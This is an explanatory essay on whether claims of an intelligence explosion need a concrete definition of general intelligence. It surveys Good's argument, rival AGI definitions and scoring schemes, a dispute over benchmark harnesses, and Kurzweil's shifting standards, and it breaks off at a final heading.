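# Does talk of an intelligence explosion need a concrete definition of general intelligence?

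## What does the intelligence explosion claim say?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which the capability of AI systems rises rapidly and far beyond the human level because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on how such a process could unfold, leading AI companies increasingly talk of having an AI system do more and more of the work on its successor, and they both hope and fear that this could radically speed up progress. Critics object that the idea is empty until someone defines general intelligence and explains what it would mean for one system to be twice as intelligent as another. People have used the phrase to mean rather different things, so judging that objection requires some care about what the claim is.

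Alan Turing anticipated Good in 1951, when he remarked that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), six years before the famous version of his claim. He wrote that a machine that was "good enough" could start designing an even better machine, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at this point.

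### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

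The argument concerns only what would follow if someone built the first such machine. Separately, Good thought that someone would more probably than not build one within the twentieth century.

"Intelligence", or some word standing in for it, has a different role at each step. In the definition the word is "intellectual". Good compares the machine with the cleverest human and requires it to far surpass that person at all intellectual activities, but he does not list those activities or say what makes an activity intellectual. Because he requires the machine to win at all of them, nobody has to decide how much chess counts against prose. A machine that beat every human at chess but wrote worse prose than a good novelist would not qualify. Good does not say how wide a margin "far" requires.

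The premise about machine design is much weaker, since it requires only that the list of intellectual activities include designing machines. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), an essay defending Good, makes this ability the one absolute prerequisite for an explosion. It argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability, starts an explosion only if it can understand and improve its own design. An AGI just smart enough to be a general household servant might not be able to do that. Loosemore says the explosion begins when a sufficiently well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

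With "even better machines" the argument gets harder to pin down. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that humans can design. If it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably produce something better than itself, as long as there is room for improvement. But better at what? A successor that was merely cheaper or more reliable would not leave anyone's intelligence behind. For the process to continue, the successor has to be better at intellectual work, and at machine design in particular, so that it can do the same again. Good does not spell out this repetition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls it implicit in his argument: a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and each is more capable than the last. (The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument explicit premises for these steps.)

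In Good's conclusion, "explosion" suggests a large and sudden increase, and "far behind" suggests a wide gap, but Good gives no unit for measuring either.

I. J. Good estimated what an ultraintelligent machine would cost and what it would be worth, but he attached no figure to how intelligent it would be. He guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, then "at double the cost" it could probably exhibit ultraintelligence. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and proposed to value an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he conceded that the value might be negative. His introduction mentions that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, but he uses that definition to make a point about estimating probabilities,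 not to argue for the explosion.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an earlier paper, comes closer to a ranking. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense. A small percentage more would buy the level of "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The result would be "an explosive development in science", where "explosive", according to a note, means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. The 1962 explosion is therefore in the pace of scientific discovery. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful", but he bet against it.

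### The loop and its possible outcomes

The process Good described is usually called recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI does part or all of the work of building its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term very broadly, to include an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, and cases where humans still do nearly all the work. In this sense the loop has already begun in a small way, since AI has helped to find better methods for training neural networks and to write the code for new AI systems. Good also had in mind both machines that modify themselves and machines that build new ones. In reply to a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, he pointed out that the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition.

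Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism, and an intelligence explosion is only one of the things it might lead to. The gains could fizzle out after a few rounds, or research could settle at some multiple of its old speed. Evidence that AI now helps to build AI is therefore not yet evidence of an explosion. Even among people who do expect one, at least three different claims are in circulation, each adding something to the one before:

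1. AI systems will end up far beyond humans through research that AI systems do themselves.
2. The rise will also be fast, or will accelerate.
3. The growth will be singular, meaning that capability would pass every finite level before some fixed date if the model held.

Loosemore requires only the first. Even a climb that took a century would leave the world very different for the rest of history, and he would count it as "an explosion of sorts". He puts its size at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, but explains this figure by the rate of research, with AI systems making discoveries and inventions 100 or 1,000 times as fast as humans do. At the upper end, if the whole factor came from speed of thought, an AI scientist could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. The figure measures the speed of research, and it is not obvious that it also measures intelligence.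 *Intelligence explosion*, an encyclopedia entry on the LessWrong Wiki, which belongs to the discussion forum of that name, also treats speed as optional. Its basic version is a loop that runs until it meets some limit, conjectured to be far above human intelligence. In the "strong version", or hard takeoff, the loop reaches that limit very quickly, and a soft takeoff differs only in speed.

The second claim contains an "or" because a fast rise and an accelerating rise are different. If AI made research ten times faster and kept it at that speed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* regards this as dangerous in itself, even though the underlying curve would keep the same shape. Growth that rose from 1% a year to 2% over a century would be accelerating, but it would not be alarming. The worrying case combines the two, as when a measure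 of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after.

Even if that pattern continued, it would not be singular growth, which requires something stronger and depends on how short each cycle of the loop can become. People who use singular models usually claim only that such a curve could fit a substantial part of the rise before something stopped it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite on a certain date.

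Good plainly asserted the first claim. Loosemore also credits him with part of the second, the view that a human-level AGI would probably become a significantly transhuman one "in a short space of time". Good's 1965 sentences give no duration, but his 1962 paper supports this reading, since it predicts "giant strides every month" on problems such as those of medicine. His 1965 argument does not establish the third claim, and does not need to.

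### Four things "a concrete definition" can mean

Just as the intelligence explosion claim has several versions, a critic who asks for a definition may want any of four things. Ordinary quantities such as height and athletic ability show how much these four differ.

A working definition is the least demanding kind. It is a rough description that identifies the subject well enough to begin, and people expect to revise it. "Athletic ability is what makes people good at running, jumping, throwing and the like" is enough for a first conversation between a coach and a doctor, though it leaves open whether darts counts.

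A threshold definition separates what meets a standard from what doesn't, regardless of the margin. For example, if a fairground ride has a minimum height of 1.40 metres, a child who is barely tall enough may ride, just like one who is much taller.

An ordering ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Two children can find out who is taller by standing back to back, without a ruler. An ordering is called partial if some pairs can't be ranked. Athletic ability may be only partially ordered. A woman who beats her sister in every event is the better athlete, but there may be no answer to whether a champion marathon runner is a better athlete than a champion weightlifter.

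A ratio scale starts from a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. A two-metre adult is twice as tall as a one-metre child, whether measured in feet or metres. "Twice as athletic" has no such meaning, although one person can run twice as far as another or lift twice the weight.

Anyone with a ratio scale can use it to rank things and set a pass mark, but a ranking or a pass mark isn't enough to construct a ratio scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even if everyone agreed on a single ranking of all AI systems by intelligence, it would remain very unclear which numbers to assign to them.

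Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is a threshold. This made his forecast roughly checkable, and the forecast failed, because the twentieth century ended without a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything. But a threshold does not distinguish between machines that are above it, and the explosion is supposed to take place among those machines.

### The objection

The simplest form of the objection is that people must be able to say what something is before they can claim it will increase enormously, and nobody can say what general intelligence is. If so, the claim that it will explode has no definite meaning, and there is nothing in it to believe or deny.

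The lack of an agreed definition of intelligence is not really in dispute. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which goes on to propose a formal measure for machines, opens by stating that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and adds that the problem is especially acute for artificial systems that differ greatly from humans. An intelligence explosion would produce such systems. Loosemore concedes that no measure of general intelligence is at once precise, objectively defined and usable far beyond the human range. He thinks this matters little, because he takes "intelligence explosion" to be a qualitative concept for which a common-sense understanding of intelligence is enough.

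The dispute, then, is over whether talk of an intelligence explosion is meaningless without a definition of general intelligence, and "no definition" is ambiguous in the way just described. People can lack a ratio scale for something and still have a usable ordering of it, or lack a complete ordering and still agree on clear cases. The claim that AI will end up far beyond humans may also require less of a definition than the claims that its growth will accelerate or be singular. The objection could succeed against one of these three claims and fail against another, depending on which kind of definition is missing.

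## Why do definitions of general intelligence conflict?

Researchers have offered many definitions of general intelligence, some with formulas or scoring sheets, but they disagree about which systems qualify. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI was already here, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that no one can agree on what the term means. Huang's modest standard, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

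Most of the more careful definitions fall into four groups. A system can qualify by matching people's performance, by achieving goals in many environments, by learning new skills efficiently, or by passing the kind of test battery psychologists give people.

### Matching people's performance

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems on performance and generality. It measures performance against people who have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's written English only with that of fluent, literate adults. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one beats everyone. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks a system covers. AlphaFold,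 DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman by this standard in 2023, but only at that task. ChatGPT and its rivals of that year counted as general but only emerging, because they were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not yet at most.

Each rung is a threshold definition, and together the rungs give a coarse ordering. Ray Kurzweil's standard, an AI that can do everything a typical adult can, is also a threshold definition. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. Suppose a system does 70% of office tasks at the expert level and fails the rest completely. Depending on the tasks and share chosen, it could be an expert general system or not a general system at all.

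The ladder also stops at "better than everyone", so two superhuman systems share a rung however far apart they are.

### Achieving goals in any environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left people out of their definition entirely. In *Universal Intelligence* they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

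Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a fixed reference computer. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. The agent's intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its weighted expected rewards across all environments in E.

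On paper this does everything a critic could ask of a definition. It assigns a number to every agent, so it ranks any two of them, and the numbers don't stop being informative at the human level. But nobody can calculate it. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given environment. (Researchers can approximate it, at the price of choosing which environments to try.)

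The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a sufficiently perverse choice of machine can put a very simple agent near the top of the scale. Most people would reject such a machine as unnatural, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

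### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against treating skill as intelligence. Developers can make a program skilled at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or by training the program on an enormous number of examples. A program that plays superb chess after millions of games may have shown less intelligence than a child who plays passably after twenty games.

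Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. His formula is long, but its core is a ratio:

$$\text{intelligence}\;\approx\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\left[\text{value}\times\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

"Priors" means the information about the task that the system starts with, and "experience" means how much practice it gets. "Generalization difficulty" measures how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on. "Value" is how important people consider skill at the task, which Chollet acknowledges is subjective.

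The first two families of definitions would rank the chess program above the child at chess, because they measure only results. Chollet's would probably rank the child first. More facts about the program or the child would not settle the disagreement, since both sides already know how each plays and how each learned.

### Testing machines like people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete of the four definitions. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental ability into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend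 to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad domains from the theory, adapt tasks from human test batteries, and give each domain 10 points out of 100. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
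| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | novel problems, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
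| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The tasks are often easy for people. A system loses points if it can't remember the next day what a user mentioned, or can't find its way through a drawn maze. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to differ somewhat. In August 2026, their website for the framework still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it had none for models released in 2026.

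*A Definition of AGI* anticipates much of the criticism. It concedes that other weightings could be reasonable, that the example questions are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and that the total score could mislead. A system might score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The paper therefore recommends reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

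Even "equal weights" depends on how someone divides the mind into abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which reuses the ten domains, reports that the standard list of broad human abilities has sixteen entries. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that concern the body, the senses or specialist knowledge. The standard list has a single entry for long-term memory storage and retrieval, but the scoring sheet has one domain for each, so long-term memory counts for 20 points. If it were one of nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 61%.

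A bigger choice is whether to count physical abilities at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a framework for interpreting the performance of AI systems, draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. The other half is an average over quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, so a system with perfect reasoning but no body would score 50%. The same system would lose no points for lacking a body on the scoring sheet above, because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

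Chatbots compensate for poor memory by keeping very long conversations in view or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of general ability. They may well be right that the workarounds break down over weeks of work. But people write things down too, and few would say that a doctor who keeps notes on her patients is hiding a defect. Anyone defining general intelligence therefore has to decide whether such aids count as part of the system.

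### Two systems and three abilities

Most of these difficulties arise because AI systems have uneven abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single total score loses less information about a person than about an AI system. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, a combination not found in human adults.

Take two invented systems, Ash and Birch, with scores out of 100 on three abilities:

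| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Learning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Birch | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Someone who cares about breadth might weight the three equally. Ash then scores (90 + 80 + 10) / 3 = 60 and Birch scores (60 + 60 + 50) / 3 ≈ 57, so Ash is more intelligent by this measure.

Someone else might think that a system needs to learn from experience to be useful over months of work, and so give learning half the weight and reasoning and knowledge a quarter each. Ash then gets 22.5 + 20 + 5 = 47.5 and Birch gets 15 + 15 + 25 = 55, so Birch is more intelligent by these weights. Neither person has made a measurement error, and both sets of weights are reasonable. If reasoning and knowledge split the remaining weight equally, Birch ranks higher once learning gets more than about 38%.

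The ranking also depends on the averaging rule. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness point for point. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, lowers the result more when one score is weak. With the weights still equal, it gives Ash about 42 and Birch about 56, so Birch wins. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for balance on the ground that a person with an extreme deficiency in one faculty usually functions poorly overall, and it compares models under a range of averaging rules. A geometric mean of the ten domain scores above would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both scored zero for memory storage. That seems too harsh, since GPT-5 could do much that GPT-4 couldn't.

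Now add a third system, Cedar, with scores of 90, 85 and 50. Cedar is at least as good as Ash on every ability and better on two of them, and the same is true of Cedar and Birch. This relation is called dominance. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are two systems' scores on ability i, and $w_i$ is the weight of that ability, the difference between their totals is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-b_i)$$

and if no bracket is negative, no choice of positive weights can make the sum negative. The converse holds too. If each system leads on at least one ability, then putting nearly all the weight on an ability where the first leads puts the first ahead, and putting it on one where the second leads puts the second ahead. So dominance is the only case in which the ranking doesn't depend on the weights. It also survives a change of averaging rule, as long as a higher score on an ability never lowers the total.

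This gives a partial ordering of the kind described earlier for athletes, and it isn't empty. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven, so everyone who accepts the domain scores can agree that GPT-5 is more capable, whatever they think of equal weights. (How much more is another matter.)

Rival frontier models can lead on different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra solves 97.6% of a very hard set of mathematics problems, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solves 87.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, Astra gets 57.2% and Fable 5.1 gets 65.0%. Anyone who says which model is "more intelligent" is therefore relying on some weighting of the tests, whether or not they have written it down.

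### One model, two scores

Astra's release also set off an argument about AGI, much of it over a single test, ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. Following his emphasis on learning, ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

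ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness was different, meaning the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can carry over from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses long histories so that earlier work isn't lost. (The two headline figures also come from different effort settings. At the maximum setting, the comparison is 62.7% against 98.6%.)

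OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games after solving open problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. According to the Astra announcement, the settings better match real-world performance and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

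That is a fair point, since a person who forgot everything after each move except what she had written down would probably struggle too. ARC Prize also has a fair point. It uses the Standard harness so that every company's model faces the same minimal conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. But it isn't fair to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol does this, and that the figures on the same harness are 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW had made this mistake in its own coverage.

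The parties drew different conclusions from these results. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It also noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the company's boldest statements at a press briefing. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and then said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Information Age reports his guess that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. He also said that for him "we are there", as quoted in NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. Some months earlier, he had told an interviewer that he expected AGI to still be uneven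 but to meet a minimum standard on almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By that definition, a system can be AGI despite gaps that would make it fail on the scoring sheet.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, took a third position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model pretty impressive and apparently a genuine advance, but he did not accept the ARC-AGI-3 result as proof of AGI. He also suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He described all these views as very tentative. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that when Huang declared a few days later that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that such announcements confuse the debate unless someone first defines AGI, and that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions.

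Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, accuses him of moving the goalposts from that definition to ten tasks he once named in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus's launch-day post doesn't quite support the charge, since he says only that it would be great to see whether Astra can make progress on the tasks. But he also doesn't score Astra on the definition's ten domains, which would have been the obvious test.

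Nobody in this exchange disputed the scores. Part of the disagreement was about evidence, since Marcus thinks the key unknown is how robust Astra's new ability is, and more testing could answer that. He had some reason to be cautious, because Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 did not extend to every benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on a broad index of tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis.

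The rest of the disagreement was about what to count. "As efficiently as a human" needs a unit of efficiency. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, so by that measure it learned more efficiently than people do. It was less efficient by cost, since the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought more than 1,400 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the benchmark.

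### Are these disagreements about values?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such choices are partly moral and political. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they sort definitions of AGI by their assumptions and argue that definitions that look purely technical contain choices about what matters and to whom. In a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they warn against assuming that such goals are value-neutral.

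One definition of general intelligence gives motor skills no weight, and another gives sensorimotor ability half the total. No experiment on an AI system could show which weight is correct, because that depends on what someone wants the score for. A nursing home has good reason to care whether a system can lift a patient out of bed, but a company that sells office software has little. The choice of a well-educated adult as the standard, and of test questions that assume a particular language and schooling, also depends on the score's purpose.

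This doesn't make every definition equally good. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people who now equate it with high benchmark scores are talking about something else. They are right that a claim of success means little if the claimant has lowered the standard. But the term's original meaning doesn't determine which standard is useful now, and "robust" and "flexible" don't specify the weights either.

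A better reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that people can fix a definition for a stated purpose even if values went into it. Governments define unemployment this way. A statistical office has to decide whether a student who would take a part-time job counts as unemployed, which is partly a judgement about what the figure is for. Once it has decided, whether unemployment has risen or fallen is a question of fact, and people can be wrong about it.

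*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes this approach to claims about AGI. It assesses definitions on points such as whether they specify whom the system must match, then applies them to a claim. The scoring sheet of Hendrycks and colleagues does well because "well-educated adult" is a specific comparison and the tests have a century of practice behind them. But it doesn't state whether performance in response to prompts is enough or whether a system must act unprompted. By this standard, a strong claim that AGI has already been achieved clearly fails for the systems tested in 2025, because they don't reach parity across the whole profile. People who dislike the standard can still agree that these systems don't meet it.

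For an intelligence explosion, the purpose of a definition is to identify when AI can take over building AI. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that their definition does this. They list "Recursive AI" separately, as an AI that can carry out all the research and development of markedly more advanced AI systems without human input. They add that some strategically relevant kinds of AI may arrive before AGI and others after it. A system might therefore be able to start recursive improvement while still failing their test, perhaps because it could not perceive rhythm, which is worth one point out of 100.

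## How good is Kurzweil's "everything a typical adult can do"?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google, has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach the human level by 2029. "Everything a typical adult can do" is a paraphrase of what he means by the human level. His own wordings differ from it and from one another, and some are much harder to meet than others.

### Kurzweil's own wordings

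Kurzweil's prediction was originally about the Turing test. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people. The machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell which it is. Turing left most of the details open. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) filled them in for a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor thought no computer would pass by 2029, because it wouldn't understand subtle human experiences and emotions.

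Under the rules of the bet, three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. All four candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave this an 85% chance.

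In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept the Turing test as his standard and took a pass to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans. He was a little more specific in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he said a valid test would show that an AI had the mastery of language and common-sense reasoning that humans have.

In interviews, Kurzweil has tended to use broader terms. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". In a Science Friday radio interview on 14 June 2024 (*‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*), he described AGI as the point where a computer can do anything a human can.

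Eight days later, Kurzweil gave a narrower definition in an email to Gary Marcus, who had taken another interview to mean that Kurzweil was moving his date to perhaps 2032. In the email, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil wrote that he had not revised or redefined his prediction, and that AGI was still AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". The remark Marcus had misread was about equalling the best human poets, which Kurzweil called a higher bar that might take longer.

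A week after the email, the *Guardian* published an interview in which Kurzweil set the bar higher again. In the passage that ZME Science quotes, he said that human-level intelligence generally means the ability of "the most skilled humans in a particular domain", and that AGI means doing everything any human can do, but better.

In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil about human-level AI in an interview. Kurzweil appears to have answered that it means "typical of all humans", not typical of a human, though the machine-made transcript in the collection *Ray Kurzweil* (2025) muddles the two speakers in places. If the words are his, he rejected the typical adult outright as the standard.

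Kurzweil's date has stayed at 2029 throughout, apart from his allowance for a few exceptional skills. One reason may be that he based it on computing power rather than a list of tasks. He told Science Friday that he had estimated that doing what humans do would take about a trillion calculations per second, and had worked out from the falling price of computing when this would be available.

### What the standard does well

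The basic idea stays the same across these variations, and it is good for many purposes. Everyone knows roughly what adults can do. Nobody needs to have a theory of intelligence to apply the standard, let alone to know the length of the shortest program that generates an environment. A manager judges a trainee by watching whether he can do the work, without measuring his intelligence, and she could judge an AI system the same way.

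The standard is also easy to apply to clear cases. A pocket calculator fails it, and so does a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, however well it does so.

Kurzweil's definition is precise enough for some disagreements. He says in *Ray Kurzweil* that several hundred AI experts attended a conference Stanford organised around his prediction. About 80% of them agreed that machines would reach the human level, but they thought it would take a hundred years. The two forecasts were seventy years apart, so it hardly mattered whether the typical adult could play chess or had been to university. Such details would matter if one person expected AGI in 2029 and another in 2032, because a change of wording could easily account for three years.

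People can tighten the standard when they need to. Kurzweil and Kapor did so for their bet, and their rules allow amendments if a rule proves unfair or unworkable. Hendrycks and colleagues did so with their ten-domain scoring sheet. "What an adult can do" is therefore a good working definition, but it is hard to use for deciding whether a particular system has passed.

### Which adult, and which tasks?

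Replacing "a typical adult" with "an educated human" may not make the standard more definite, because educated people can do very different things. A nurse, an accountant and a professional violinist can all write a letter, plan a journey and follow a recipe. Of the three, only the nurse can recognise the early signs of sepsis, only the accountant can prepare a company's accounts, and only the violinist can tell from a score how a quartet will sound.

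If an AI needs to do only what all three can do, it needs three abilities. If it has to match any one of them, it needs four. If it has to do whatever at least one of them can do, it needs six, and none of the three people would pass. Writing $T_p$ for the set of tasks that person p can do, the easiest of these readings is the intersection of the sets and the hardest is their union:

$$\bigcap_p T_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigcup_p T_p$$

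With billions of people instead of three, there is an enormous gap between the tasks everyone can do and the tasks at least one person can do. The first set is very small, since some adults can't read, while the second includes every kind of human expertise. "Typical" is a compromise that picks out the tasks most adults can do. "Any cognitive task an educated human can" could mean almost any of these sets, depending on how one reads "an".

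Kurzweil's remark to Diamandis points to the union of all people's abilities. This standard is useful for asking whether AI could replace a whole workforce, because that question calls for comparing AI systems collectively with people collectively, and differently trained copies of one system could divide the work among themselves much as people do. But it's odd to call this the human level, since no human has ever reached it. An AI that could do everything any human can, and do it better, would lack only the wide margin of superiority that Good's ultraintelligent machine has over people.

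The word "everything" causes a separate problem, because nobody has a complete list of what adults can do. A single failure would show that a system hasn't passed, but testers could never finish confirming that it had. They could try a random sample instead. A system that failed at 1% of all tasks would get through 300 randomly chosen ones without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a run with no failures would be good evidence that the system's failure rate was below 1%. But 1% of everything adults do is still a great many tasks, and the testers would need some sort of list to draw a random sample from.

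Typical adults can also do physical tasks, such as changing a nappy or carrying a sofa down a flight of stairs. Kurzweil restricted the standard to cognitive tasks in his email, but not on the radio. The boundary between cognitive and physical tasks isn't sharp, since a plumber may work out where a leak is partly by feeling along the pipe. Only text counts under the rules of the Kapor bet, so a computer could win it without being able to do any physical tasks.

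"Can do" also leaves open how reliably a system must perform. An adult who can drive does so thousands of times, usually without crashing, and nobody would say that a system can drive because it completed one trip. Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a system gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time and doesn't notice its mistakes, it completes the whole task only about 37% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they catch many of them along the way. A usable version of the standard would therefore have to include a success rate.

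It would also have to allow for learning. Few adults could do an unfamiliar job on their first morning, but many could do it after three months. Testing an AI system without any training would be unfair, and testing it only on what it already knows would leave out the ability to learn, which is one of the most useful things about adults. It would be better to give the system the training a person would get and see whether it reaches the same standard in a comparable time. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a comparable time for a machine that can read much faster than a person.

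### Passing the last task

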